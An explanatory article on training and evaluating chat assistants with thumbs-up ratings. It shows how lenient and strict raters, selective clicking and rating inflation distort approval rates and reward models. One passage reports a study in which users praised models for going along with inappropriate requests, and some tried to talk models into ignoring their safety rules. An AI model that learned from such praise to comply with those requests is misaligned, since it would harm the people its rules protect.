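# Training chat assistants on thumbs-up ratings from lenient and strict users

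## What a thumbs-up records and how it is used in training

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. A click on either one is a binary rating, a judgement of one answer with only two possible values. Companies collect these ratings from people using the product, which is much cheaper than paying annotators. Some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, have trained models on such signals.

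A thumbs-up means that an answer was good enough for the person who rated it. Each user has a standard, or threshold, which is the level of quality an answer must reach before they rate it positively. Lenient raters have low standards and strict raters have high ones. The company sees the click but not the user's standard, and this causes most of the difficulties with this kind of data.

### What a click stores

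The company receives the conversation as well as the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its commercial products, Anthropic keeps the entire conversation and the model settings for up to five years, and unlinks them from the user's ID before using them. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation around a rated answer even if the user has opted out of training.

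The thumbs-up button sits under one answer, but the user may be reacting to everything that came before it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, treats each rating as applying to the entire conversation and lists this as a limitation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at Meta, where it is hard to tell whether a rating at the end of a long exchange resulted from the last answer, an earlier one, or something in the user's own prompts.

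Users can also judge only what they notice. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant inside Google, points out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. So "quality", when applied to a thumbs-up, has to mean quality as the user saw it at that moment.

Most answers get no rating. The 372 developers in the Google study went through about 36,000 turns of conversation in nine weeks and rated roughly 200 of them, a response rate (the share of answers that get rated) of 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work. Rates for other products are also low. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public tool that reviews research papers voted up 1.5% of its comments and voted down 1.0%.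 At Meta, about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart emoji, the reaction the company chose to train on.

The people who do click are probably not a random sample of users either. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that frequent users, especially daily ones, were more likely to give thumbs ratings. Of the 78 respondents who said they gave no feedback through the interface, about a third had not known they could. The survey sought out people who had given feedback and does not represent a wider population, so it is better evidence for the direction of these differences than for their size.

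### Label, metric and complaint

A company can use the ratings to train the assistant. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes the basic loop of reinforcement learning. The developer gives the language model a prompt, scores the answers it writes, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The assistant being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

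The policy writes too many answers during training for users to rate, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. With binary ratings, developers label approved answers 1 and the others 0, then fit a classifier to predict the label. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes doing this with 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions for BlenderBot 3x, an earlier research chatbot. At Meta, Han and colleagues instead labelled an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so no reaction counted as a 0. They also raised the share of hearts in the million training examples to 10%, since at the natural rate there would have been almost nothing to learn from. The resulting score estimates how likely a user is to like the answer and also react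 to it, not just how likely the user is to like it.

A policy that chases the score alone can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a copy of the assistant as it stood before this stage of training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. In its usual form the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

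where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets how expensive straying is. Han and colleagues used a penalty of this kind. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on answers with a good or bad label; Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the best known.

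Companies also use ratings as a metric. Before a full release, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users. In this A/B test, different users get different versions, and OpenAI compares the versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The natural summary of the thumbs ratings is the approval rate, the share of submitted ratings that are positive. A company may use ratings this way without ever training on them. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this choice varies by application.

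People can also read the complaints that come with a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and the company's Playground, a test page for developers, can show a thumbs-down button that lets the user share the conversation up to that point. Cooper and Zafiroglu record that by May 2024 ChatGPT showed a menu of complaint categories after a thumbs-down. The team behind the paper-reviewing tool sorted the comments that users had voted down by type of fault. False alarms, nitpicks and unreasonable demands for detail made up 71%, and errors in reading the uploaded file another 6%. Differences in raters' standards cause trouble when a company adds up the clicks, but they do little harm when someone reads the complaints, because the reader can check whether the answer has a fault. Strict raters are, if anything, more useful here than lenient ones,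 because they complain about smaller faults.

### The threshold model

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) gives a simple, exact model of a user's standard. Every item has a score, every user has a threshold, and a user rates an item positively if and only if its score exceeds their threshold. All users agree on which items are better and differ only in their thresholds.

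In this model, ratings can rank two answers only if some user's threshold lies between their qualities. Suppose an ordinary answer has quality 0 and a good one has quality 1, while a lenient rater has a threshold of −2 and a strict one a threshold of +1. The lenient rater approves both answers, and the strict rater approves neither, because an answer's quality must exceed the threshold and the good answer's only equals it. Collecting more ratings from these two people would not reveal which answer is better.

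Real people are less consistent than that. The same user may wave an answer through on a relaxed morning and reject its equal when in a hurry. To allow for this, suppose that the user perceives the quality of an answer with some random error, and gives a thumbs-up if the perceived quality exceeds the standard. If the error follows the logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one), the chance of a thumbs-up is

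P(up) = sigmoid(quality − standard), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An answer exactly at the user's standard has a 50% chance of approval. Far above the standard the chance approaches 100%, and far below it approaches zero. Only the difference between quality and standard matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. One unit on the scale multiplies the odds of a thumbs-up by e, about 2.7. For the two raters and two kinds of answer this gives:

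| Rater | Standard | Approves ordinary answers (quality 0) | Approves good answers (quality 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| Strict | +1 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 points |

The standards and qualities are invented for illustration. With noise, both raters are informative because each approves good answers more often than ordinary ones, which neither did under the hard threshold. The step from ordinary to good multiplies the odds of approval by 2.7 for both raters. In percentage points, though, the strict rater's approval rate rises three times as much, because the lenient rater was already approving nearly everything. This difference depends on the two standards, since approval changes most when the quality of the answers is close to the rater's standard. A far stricter rater, with a standard of +4, would go only from 1.8% to 4.7%. The approval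 rate depends much more on the rater than on the quality of the answer, since the lenient rater approves 88.1% of ordinary answers and the strict rater approves only 50.0% of good ones.

### Rating one answer and comparing two

There is a way of asking that avoids the standard altogether. In a pairwise comparison the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Whatever standard the user has, it applies to both answers and drops out when one is subtracted from the other. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, has no standard in it:

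P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(quality of A − quality of B)

With qualities of 1 and 0 this is 73.1%, for the lenient rater and the strict rater alike.

Villemaud and colleagues prove that, in their noiseless model, a near-perfect ranking of n items from binary ratings takes on the order of n² users, whereas sorting by comparisons takes on the order of n log n questions. For a thousand items, ignoring constants, that is a million users against about ten thousand questions. Binary ratings require so many users because some of them must have thresholds that happen to fall in the right gaps between items.

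Comparisons are the common choice for training data, as Lambert describes, and ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers. Comparisons take more work to collect than thumbs-up ratings, since the assistant has to write two answers and the user has to read both. They also don't show whether the preferred answer was good, because both may have been bad. A thumbs-up at least shows that the answer met one user's standard.

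Han and colleagues ran a small experiment to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single ratings instead of pairs. They took an open dataset of pairs in which annotators had marked the better answer, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it was the better one and 0 if it was not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than one trained on the full pairs in the standard way, and the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew.

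That result is encouraging about the format of the data, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of users' standards. Every label in the experiment came from a comparison in which the annotator had to pick a winner and a loser, however strict or lenient they were, so their standards didn't affect the labels. Real users' thumbs don't come from forced comparisons, so their standards can affect the ratings.

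### Standard, taste and readiness to click

A user who has approved only half of the good answers she rated may be the strict rater in the table, but at least two other kinds of user would approve the same share.

A user who approves good answers only half the time may have a different taste rather than a strict standard. The threshold model assumes that everyone agrees on which answers are better, and people often don't. If the good answers are long and thorough and she wants something short, a good answer may be worth only −2 to her. With the lenient standard of −2, she then approves it 50% of the time, exactly as the strict rater does. Her ratings of other answers would distinguish her from the strict rater, because she approves ordinary short answers 88.1% of the time and so prefers them to the good ones, while the strict rater ranks answers in the same order as everyone else. A developer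 should correct the ratings for a difference in standard but not for a difference in taste, which is information about what this user wants.

Or she may differ only in how readily she clicks. Suppose the lenient rater, with the ordinary taste, rates 1% of the answers she likes and 20% of those she dislikes. She then gives a thumbs-up to 50% of the good answers she rates and 27% of the ordinary ones. These approval rates nearly match the strict rater's, even though she likes almost everything she reads. Because she is twenty times as likely to rate an answer when she dislikes it, the odds that a submitted rating is a thumbs-up are divided by twenty for every answer. Raising her standard by three units has the same effect, since e³ is about 20. Submitted ratings alone, however many there are, therefore cannot show whether a rater has a higher standard or is just more likely to click when she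 dislikes an answer.

To distinguish a strict rater from a user who is more likely to rate when annoyed, a company has to count the answers that nobody rated. The user in this example rates about 3.3% of ordinary answers and 1.9% of good ones, because good answers annoy her less often. A strict rater who clicks regardless of mood would rate both kinds at the same rate. To tell whether a rating reflects a strict standard or a personal taste, the company also has to compare several ratings by the same person, which is harder if, like Anthropic, it removes user IDs before the data reach its researchers.

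Without that information, an unusual rater can be mistaken for a bad one. In one version of their training data, the BlenderBot 3x developers removed every user whose ratings disagreed too often with the predictions of a model fitted to the rest of the data, assuming these users were careless or hostile. Suppose a similar rule were applied to equal numbers of the lenient and strict raters above, all of them honest. The majority rating would be a thumbs-up for both ordinary and good answers, so strict raters would disagree with it on 73.1% of ordinary answers and 50.0% of good ones, compared with 11.9% and 4.7% for lenient raters. The rule would therefore remove the strict raters first, although their approval rates rose more when the answer was better.

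## How lenient and strict raters distort approval rates

Suppose a company keeps every honest rater and compares two assistants by their approval rates. One always gives the ordinary answers from the running example, and the other always gives the good ones. As before, lenient raters approve 88.1% of ordinary answers and 95.3% of good ones, while strict raters approve 26.9% and 50.0%, respectively.

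If both assistants get their ratings from the same mix of lenient and strict raters, the good assistant has a higher approval rate than the ordinary one, whatever the mix. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, the good assistant scores 72.6% and the ordinary one 57.5%.

### A different mix of raters can reverse the comparison

Now let lenient raters supply 80% of the ordinary assistant's ratings, and strict raters 80% of the good assistant's:

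ordinary assistant: 0.8 × 88.08% + 0.2 × 26.89% = 75.8%

good assistant: 0.2 × 95.26% + 0.8 × 50.00% = 59.1%

Lenient and strict raters both approve the good assistant more often, yet its overall approval rate is almost 17 points lower than the other assistant's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined in different proportions. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only make the company more confident that the worse assistant is better.

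The ordinary assistant can overtake the good one only if their mixes of lenient and strict raters differ considerably. If the good assistant's ratings come equally from lenient and strict raters, the ordinary one overtakes it only when lenient raters supply more than about 75% of the ordinary one's ratings. If lenient raters supply more than 84% of the good assistant's ratings, the ordinary one cannot overtake it with any mix, because the good assistant then scores above 88.1%, the highest approval rate the ordinary one can reach. Gaps this large seem plausible between two products with different audiences, such as a free app and a tool for lawyers. They seem less likely between two versions of one product that a company assigns to users at random, although a new version can change which users bother to rate it.

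A much smaller shift in the mix can move an approval rate over time. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of positive ratings in their Claude samples fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November. Each month's sample held 42,857 ratings, so the 2.3-point drop is far too large to be chance. But in the running example, an assistant whose answers stay ordinary would lose 2.3 points if just 4% of its ratings moved from lenient raters to strict ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with general traffic, because the raters selected themselves, but they consider trends within the ratings informative. Those trends are informative only if the mix of raters stays fairly steady, which readers can't determine from the approval rate alone.

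### Lenient raters reveal little near the ceiling

Even with identical mixes, some raters provide much less information than others. A company that wants to tell the good assistant from the ordinary one might use a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the assistants were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and if they differ as much as supposed here, it would detect this 80% of the time. The number of independent ratings needed for each version is approximately

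n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The bracket measures the noise in the ratings, and the denominator is the square of the difference the test has to detect. For lenient raters the bracket is 0.150 and the difference 0.072, which gives about 230 ratings per version. Strict raters' clicks are noisier, with a bracket of 0.447, but the difference is 0.231, and about 66 ratings are enough.

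The contrast grows as the assistant improves. The table repeats the calculation for further steps of one unit in quality, with the standards unchanged.

| Qualities compared | Ratings per version, lenient raters | Ratings per version, strict raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 230 | 66 |
| 1 and 2 | 570 | 66 |
| 2 and 3 | 1,500 | 106 |

The lenient raters' approval rises from 88.1% to 95.3%, then to 98.2% and 99.3%, so each equal step in quality raises approval by less. A company whose raters are mostly lenient could make real improvements that barely change its approval rate.

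Very strict raters also make it hard to compare versions. A rater with a standard of +4 rejects nearly everything, so telling ordinary answers from good ones would take about 570 of her ratings per version. Even the most informative rater for this comparison, whose standard of 0.5 is halfway between the quality of ordinary and good answers, would need to give about 62 ratings per version.

Needing 230 ratings per version from lenient users, or 66 from strict ones, is a small requirement for a product with millions of users but can be a large one for an internal tool. At the 0.6% response rate of Google's coding assistant, a company would have to serve about 38,000 answers per version to collect 230 ratings and 11,000 to collect 66. Nam and colleagues counted roughly 200 ratings, which would be enough to compare two versions if the developers were all strict, but less than half of what the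 company would need if they were all lenient.

### Who presses the button

How rare ratings are depends on whether one counts users, conversations or messages. In the first months of BlenderBot 3, a public research chatbot Meta released in 2022, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contained one, but only about 4.5% of the bot's messages received one. At Google, Nam and colleagues found that 2% of conversations contained a rating, more than three times the share of individual turns that did. They sampled only developers who had made more than ten requests in the period, so their figures leave out people who tried the tool briefly.

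Response rates also vary between groups of users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* separates out BlenderBot conversations in which a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages, a rough sign of hostile or provocative use. Users rated 3.1% of the bot's messages in those conversations and 5.0% in the others. The flagged conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages but supplied only 20% of the ratings. Any group that rates less often than others loses weight in the approval rate, however lenient or strict it is.

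The BlenderBot data also allow a rough estimate of how far users' ratings differ from other people's. The developers asked crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, to judge samples of the bot's messages, with three workers voting on each. The crowdworkers called 82.5% of the unrated messages good, along with 89.7% of the messages that users had liked, 53.2% of those marked nonsensical, and 38.4% of those marked off topic. Weighting each kind of rated message by how often it occurred suggests that crowdworkers would call about 68% of all rated messages good, while users approved about 48% of them.

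Two effects therefore lower the users' figure. Users tended to rate messages that the crowdworkers also considered worse than average, which accounts for the gap between 82.5% and 68%. On the messages they did rate, users' approval rate was 20 points lower than the crowdworkers'. Stricter standards could produce this second gap, but so could different tastes or a habit of clicking mainly when annoyed. The crowdworkers' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the crowdworkers had not asked the questions and may have missed what the user wanted.

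*BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports ratings from early users of the same chatbot, whom Meta had attracted with a limited advertising campaign. They rated a little over 6% of turns, and about 61% of the ratings for the larger version of the model were positive, compared with roughly half over the longer period. The later users may have been stricter or asked for harder things.

People may also click mostly when an answer is much better or worse than they expected. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examines about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Ratings cluster at the ends of the one-to-five scale, which the paper attributes to people rating after strong experiences. That explanation is reasonable, though some people use only the ends of a scale regardless of how they feel. The average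 rating was 3.44 overall and 3.84 among users who had started a task, so the overall average also depends on how many raters had started one.

A tendency to click when annoyed lowers approval rates but doesn't change which assistant scores higher, because it reduces both assistants' odds of approval by the same factor. Suppose users are twenty times as likely to rate an answer they dislike as one they like. With the even mix of lenient and strict raters, the ordinary assistant's approval rate falls from 57.5% to 6.3% and the good one's from 72.6% to 11.7%. Both rates are now useless as estimates of how many users were satisfied, but the good assistant's is still higher.

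The versions' ranking can change if users' tendency to rate answers they dislike differs between versions. In this example, the good assistant loses its lead once that tendency is about twice as strong among its users as among the ordinary assistant's users. A more prominent thumbs-down button in one version might cause such a difference. To estimate the true approval rate, a company needs a statistical correction for the answers nobody rated. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployment with 34% approval and an estimated true quality of 83%, but that estimate comes from a separate document, and the paper's own test uses simulated feedback.

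Selection also affects which kinds of requests draw approval. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for typed praise and complaints in two public collections of user conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people test models, and WildChat, from a free chat service. In both, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for toxicity than random ones. Reading through examples, Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, the requests that drew praise were also of lower quality than average, often because the user was trying to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules, whereas in WildChat they were of higher quality. The study measured typed praise rather than thumbs-up ratings, and the automatic classifier used for the larger samples matched human labels on only 55% of turns when choosing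 between praise, complaint and neither. Still, the difference between the two sites is a good reason to expect the meaning of a positive rating to vary between products.

Users also type complaints more often than praise. In the Google data, about 7% of developers' turns carried negative sentiment and 1% positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers often have to write a correction to get a better answer, but never need to write a compliment. An approval rate computed from messages like these would be about 12%, while three-quarters of Claude's thumbs ratings were positive. The products and users differ too, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to compare scores from different channels.

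Users give feedback much more often when asked. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked 11 users of a genetics assistant to submit feedback after each completed analysis. Each user's submissions equalled 67% to 100% of their number of conversations, and true coverage was probably higher because one analysis could span several conversations. Near-complete coverage largely removes the bias from who chooses to give feedback and when. But these users had agreed to take part in a study, and a company that asked all its users for feedback after every answer would soon annoy them.

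### One person, many clicks

An approval rate weights every rating equally, so users who rate more often have more influence on it. Suppose the good assistant has ten users, nine lenient and one strict. If each rates one answer, the expected approval rate is 90.7%. If the strict user rates nine answers and the others still rate one each, it drops to 72.6%. An ordinary assistant with the same ten users, each rating once, would score 82.0% and appear better than the good assistant, only because the strict user rated the good assistant more often.

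Surveys and logs suggest that people do differ this much in how often they rate. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 400 respondents had given ChatGPT a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 53% of them said they did so at least about half the times they used it. The association between frequent use and rating was weak (0.17 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect). These rates are self-reported, and rates even close to that high would be hard to reconcile with most products' logs. In the BlenderBot data, ratings were clustered, averaging about two and a half per conversation that had any.

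Voluntary feedback can come disproportionately from a few people, as in this example from outside chat. *The User Feedback on SentiWordNet* (2013) counts 3,510 corrections that visitors submitted to an online dictionary of positive and negative words. They came from 1,209 internet addresses, an average of 2.9 each, but the number per address followed a power law, with most addresses sending very few corrections and a few sending many.

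Repeated ratings from one person also carry less information than the same number from different people, because they all share that person's standard. If each of a group of users gives m ratings, N ratings in total are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. For ordinary answers and equal numbers of lenient and strict users, ρ is 0.38. A thousand ratings from a hundred people who rate ten answers each are therefore worth about 225 ratings from separate people. A company that put the full thousand into the sample-size formula above would be far too confident in its result.

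Giving every user equal weight would stop heavy raters from dominating, but it isn't obviously right. Someone who reads a hundred answers a day has more experience of the assistant than someone who reads one a month, and a company may want its metric to reflect that. However, the number of ratings a person gives depends on how inclined they are to rate answers as well as how much they use the assistant.

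### Ranking many answers with unknown standards

The same problem is harder for a company that wants to rank many answers rather than just two assistants. Villemaud and colleagues calculate how hard it is in their noiseless threshold model.

The first user rates 1,000 unranked answers, sorting them into an approved pile and a rejected pile. Every approved answer is better than every rejected one, but the order within each pile remains unknown. A stricter user can split the approved pile in two, and a more lenient one can split the rejected pile. Each new user splits at most one pile, the one that contains their approval threshold. Two answers stay tied until a user's threshold falls between their scores.

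Ranking two answers with very close scores can take a long time. Suppose scores and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, with thresholds spread evenly. If two scores differ by g, the company must wait for 1/g users on average before one has a threshold between them. When the scores are random, very small gaps are common enough that the average of 1/g is infinite. Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking is therefore infinite, even for two answers.

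So they ask how many users it takes to get nearly everything right. They measure the error by taking the two most different rankings that fit all the ratings, and adding up how many places each item moves between them. When there are many more users (m) than items (n), the expected error is approximately

2 × D × n² / m

where D equals 1 if the thresholds and scores have the same distribution. The formula has a simple explanation when both are spread evenly. There are about n²/2 pairs of items, and each pair has about a 2/m chance that no threshold falls between its members, which leaves about n²/m pairs tied. Each tied pair adds 2 to the error, since both items could be one place off. For 1,000 answers, 10,000 users leave an error of about 200, and a million users reduce it to 2, a single tied pair. To keep the error constant as the number of items grows, the number of users has to grow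 with n².

At most 999 of those million users affect the ranking, because sorting 1,000 answers completely takes 999 splits and each user makes at most one. If the company knew everyone's threshold in advance, it could collect ratings only from the users it needed. Since it doesn't, it can't tell which users are useful until they have rated something. Finding one new user's threshold takes several ratings. Villemaud and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this by binary search. It shows the user an answer from a middle pile, then one from a worse pile if they approve or a better pile if they don't, and so on. With 1,000 answers, this takes up to about ten ratings per user.

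If every user had the same threshold for giving a thumbs-up, the ratings could only divide answers into two groups. A filter that removes strict raters, such as one that drops users who disagree with the majority, therefore loses the thresholds that could separate the best answers from the merely good ones. But if a company doesn't know each user's threshold, it needs ratings from a great many people to make use of these differences. Pairwise comparisons avoid the need for so many raters.

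A company that needs only a rough ranking can collect fewer ratings, on the order of n log n, which is the same order as a full sort by comparisons. With as many users as items, and matching distributions, the worst-case error of such a ranking averages between one and two places per item. It takes on the order of n² ratings to tell nearly equal items apart, but that matters little if the company only wants to separate bad answers from good ones.

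The factor D measures how badly the thresholds fit the items:

D = ∫ f(x)² / g(x) dx

where f is the density of the items' scores and g the density of the users' thresholds. The number of users needed for a given error is proportional to D. Suppose, as a simplified case, that all the answers are spread evenly over the top half of the scale, but only a tenth of the users have thresholds there, also spread evenly. Then D is 10, and the company needs ten times as many users. If nobody has a threshold among the answers, D is infinite. Thresholds in places where there are no answers do no harm beyond wasting those users' time.

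Villemaud and colleagues simulated mismatched distributions, but the mismatch was mild (D = 1.2). An assistant that keeps improving while its users' standards stay the same would produce a much worse mismatch, because more and more of its answers would exceed almost everyone's threshold. This is the same ceiling that occurs with lenient raters, but without noise.

The model assumes that there is no noise and that everyone agrees on the order, which limits how directly these results apply to chat. Villemaud and colleagues expect that relaxing either assumption would make ranking harder. That seems right for disagreement about what is good, but it is less clear for noise. In the running example, the lenient and strict raters can distinguish ordinary answers from good ones only because of noise. It helps there because the company can average over many ratings of answers of the same kind.

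A company usually can't use ratings to tell which of two individual chat answers is better. In the model, many users rate the same items, and the platform chooses which item each user sees next. A chat assistant writes each answer for one person, who is usually the only one to rate it, so no rater's threshold can separate it from an answer written for someone else. The company has to pool ratings across different answers and people, so the mix of lenient and strict raters affects the result again.

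## How raters respond to the rating rule, and how to word the question

In the threshold model, every user has a fixed standard, but people can change theirs, especially once they learn what a rating does. Approval depends only on the gap between an answer's quality and the user's standard, so it rises by the same amount whether the answers get one unit better or every user's standard falls by one unit. A company cannot tell from a rising approval rate alone which of these happened.

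Online marketplaces, where buyers have rated sellers for decades, provide detailed evidence of moving standards.

### Rising scores on a labour market

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. When a job ended, the employer could rate the worker from one to five stars on six qualities, including skill and communication, and the site combined these into one score. About 82% of employers left ratings, so bias from who chooses to rate is a much smaller worry here than with chat assistants.

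The average score rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with about half a star of that rise coming in 2007. The share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Scores of three stars or fewer were common in the early years and had almost vanished by the end. Average scores also rose on four other marketplaces, for freelance work, home rentals, durable goods rentals and local services.

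Ratings may have risen because workers got better or because employers lowered their standards. To separate the two, Filippas and colleagues used employers' written comments as a second measure of satisfaction, since employers had less reason to inflate them. They trained a model on comments from the earliest quarter of their data to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to all later comments. If better service explained the whole rise, the comments would have grown warmer and the predicted ratings would have risen as much as the real ones. From the start of 2006 to the start of 2016, the real average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. About 68% of the rise was therefore not reflected in the comments. Filippas and colleagues attribute that share to lower standards and call it reputation inflation.

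The figure depends on the method. In an earlier version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) also trained the model on a larger set of later comments, which lowered the share to 57%. They then compared identical sentences in comments from 2008 and 2015, without the model. Across 7,300 matched pairs, the same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half of the 0.21-star rise in the overall average between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. A still earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards.

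All of these estimates assume that words kept their meaning. If employers came to write "great" about work they would once have called good, the comments inflated too, and inflation's true share of the rise is higher than estimated. The opposite change would make it lower, but seems less likely. The estimates vary widely, but even the lowest is consistent with the conclusion of the published version, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), that much of the rise came from inflation.

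From June 2014 the site also asked employers for a private score from 0 to 10, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose. Before June 2014, the private question had been whether the employer would hire the worker again. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost no employers publicly criticised a worker they had praised privately.

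Ratings on other marketplaces are also near the top of the scale. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, cite figures for eBay, where the average seller has 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller 100%, and for Airbnb, where 74% of guest reviews give five stars. Buyers are less satisfied than these ratings suggest. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, cite a finding that more eBay transactions end in a dispute than in negative feedback.

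On the scale of the running example, a seller with 99.3% approval is about five units above the buyers' standard. A seller one unit better would get 99.7%. Telling the two apart would take about 3,800 ratings of each seller, compared with the 230 it takes to tell ordinary answers from good ones with lenient raters.

### Why raters are generous

Employers seem to have rated workers leniently mainly because they did not want to damage the workers' prospects. In March 2015 the labour market announced that it would start publishing averages of the private scores. It updated a worker's average only after five new scores had come in, so the worker could not tell who had given which. Filippas and colleagues report that private scores began rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Anonymity should have protected employers from revenge by the workers they rated, which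 leaves reluctance to harm the workers as the explanation, although a vaguer fear of repercussions could have had the same effect.

Reciprocity plays some part. Sellers sometimes offer discounts in exchange for reviews, which may leave buyers feeling obliged to leave a kind one. In a survey by the labour market, 20% of employers said they had felt pressured to leave more positive feedback. But direct retaliation through ratings can't explain the trend, because all five marketplaces stop users from answering a bad rating with one of their own. When Airbnb began revealing the host's and the guest's reviews at the same time, five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%.

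Ratings can also look generous because unhappy users don't leave any. Garg and Johari cite an Airbnb study in which prompting more guests to write reviews brought in more negative ones.

Reluctance to harm explains why scores are high but not why they keep rising, which Filippas and colleagues attribute to a shifting idea of what is normal. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating marks someone out as worse than average and loses them work. An employer who would have readily given four stars in 2007 hesitates in 2012 and gives five, which pushes the average up again. The norm can rise so high that an Uber driver whose average falls to 4.6 risks losing access to the platform.

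They also give a formal model, in which ratings are simply good or bad. An employer who received bad work gains a benefit b from rating honestly, but suffers a fraction c of the worker's loss of future pay, Δw. The employer therefore conceals the bad experience if

b ≤ c × Δw

The loss Δw depends on how many other employers are honest. Suppose half the workers succeed on 80% of jobs and half on 20%. A bad rating lowers a worker's next wage by 36% of the value of a successful job if every employer is honest, but by only 18% if all the others hide bad work. The loss is smaller in the second case because a good rating is then only weak evidence of skill, so a worker who has one earns less.

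In this two-rating version, dishonesty reduces the downside of honesty, so the process slows and settles. Ratings can spiral until four stars is an insult only if the scale has middle scores, and thumbs ratings have none. That is a reason to expect less drift with thumbs, although eBay's 99.3% figure shows that a simple positive rating can become nearly universal too.

### What carries over to a chatbot

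A chatbot has no wages or customers to lose when a user clicks thumbs-down, and other users don't see the click. Filippas and colleagues expect little rating inflation where raters lose nothing by being honest, and give film and product reviews as examples. They cite two studies of Amazon in which average ratings fell over time. Chat ratings look more like product ratings than like eBay's. About half of BlenderBot's ratings were positive, and about three-quarters of Claude's. This is weak evidence about why people rate as they do, though, because the share of positive ratings would also be lower if users clicked mainly when annoyed. Some people may also find it rude to give a chatbot a thumbs-down, and marketplace data can't show how common that is.

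Users also have little reason to fear retaliation. A chat assistant doesn't rate its users or warn other assistants about them, and it cannot refuse to work for someone who rated it harshly.

Habits about what a top rating means carry over more easily, because they don't depend on anyone getting hurt. When the labour market launched a new star scale in 2007, the average started at about 3.8. When it added a new 0-to-5 question in 2018, the average over the first three months was 4.59. Garg and Johari suggest that users had learned to treat the top score as the normal one. People who have learned the same from taxi and delivery apps might give a chatbot a thumbs-up for any answer without an obvious fault. That would make them lenient from their first day, but it would not make them more lenient every year, because chat users don't see an average that their own ratings have to match.

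Marketplace-style inflation therefore seems unlikely to explain a rising approval rate at a chat company. But this is an argument from analogy, because neither Filippas and colleagues nor Garg and Johari studied chat assistants, and their data cannot show how chat users' standards have changed.

### Rising expectations and strategic ratings

Chat users might adapt in two ways that matter less in marketplaces. First, their expectations could rise as assistants improve. A user who was impressed by working code in 2023 may now be annoyed by code that needs one correction. Rising expectations would lower approval, the opposite of inflation, and hide real progress.

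Suppose an assistant's answers improve from ordinary to good, and lenient and strict users give equal numbers of ratings. If the users' standards don't change, approval rises from 57.5% to 72.6%. If everyone's standard rises by half a unit, approval reaches 65.1%, and if standards rise by a full unit, it stays at 57.5%. If all raters shared one standard, a rise of just 0.12 units would account for the 2.3-point monthly fall in the share of Claude ratings that are positive.

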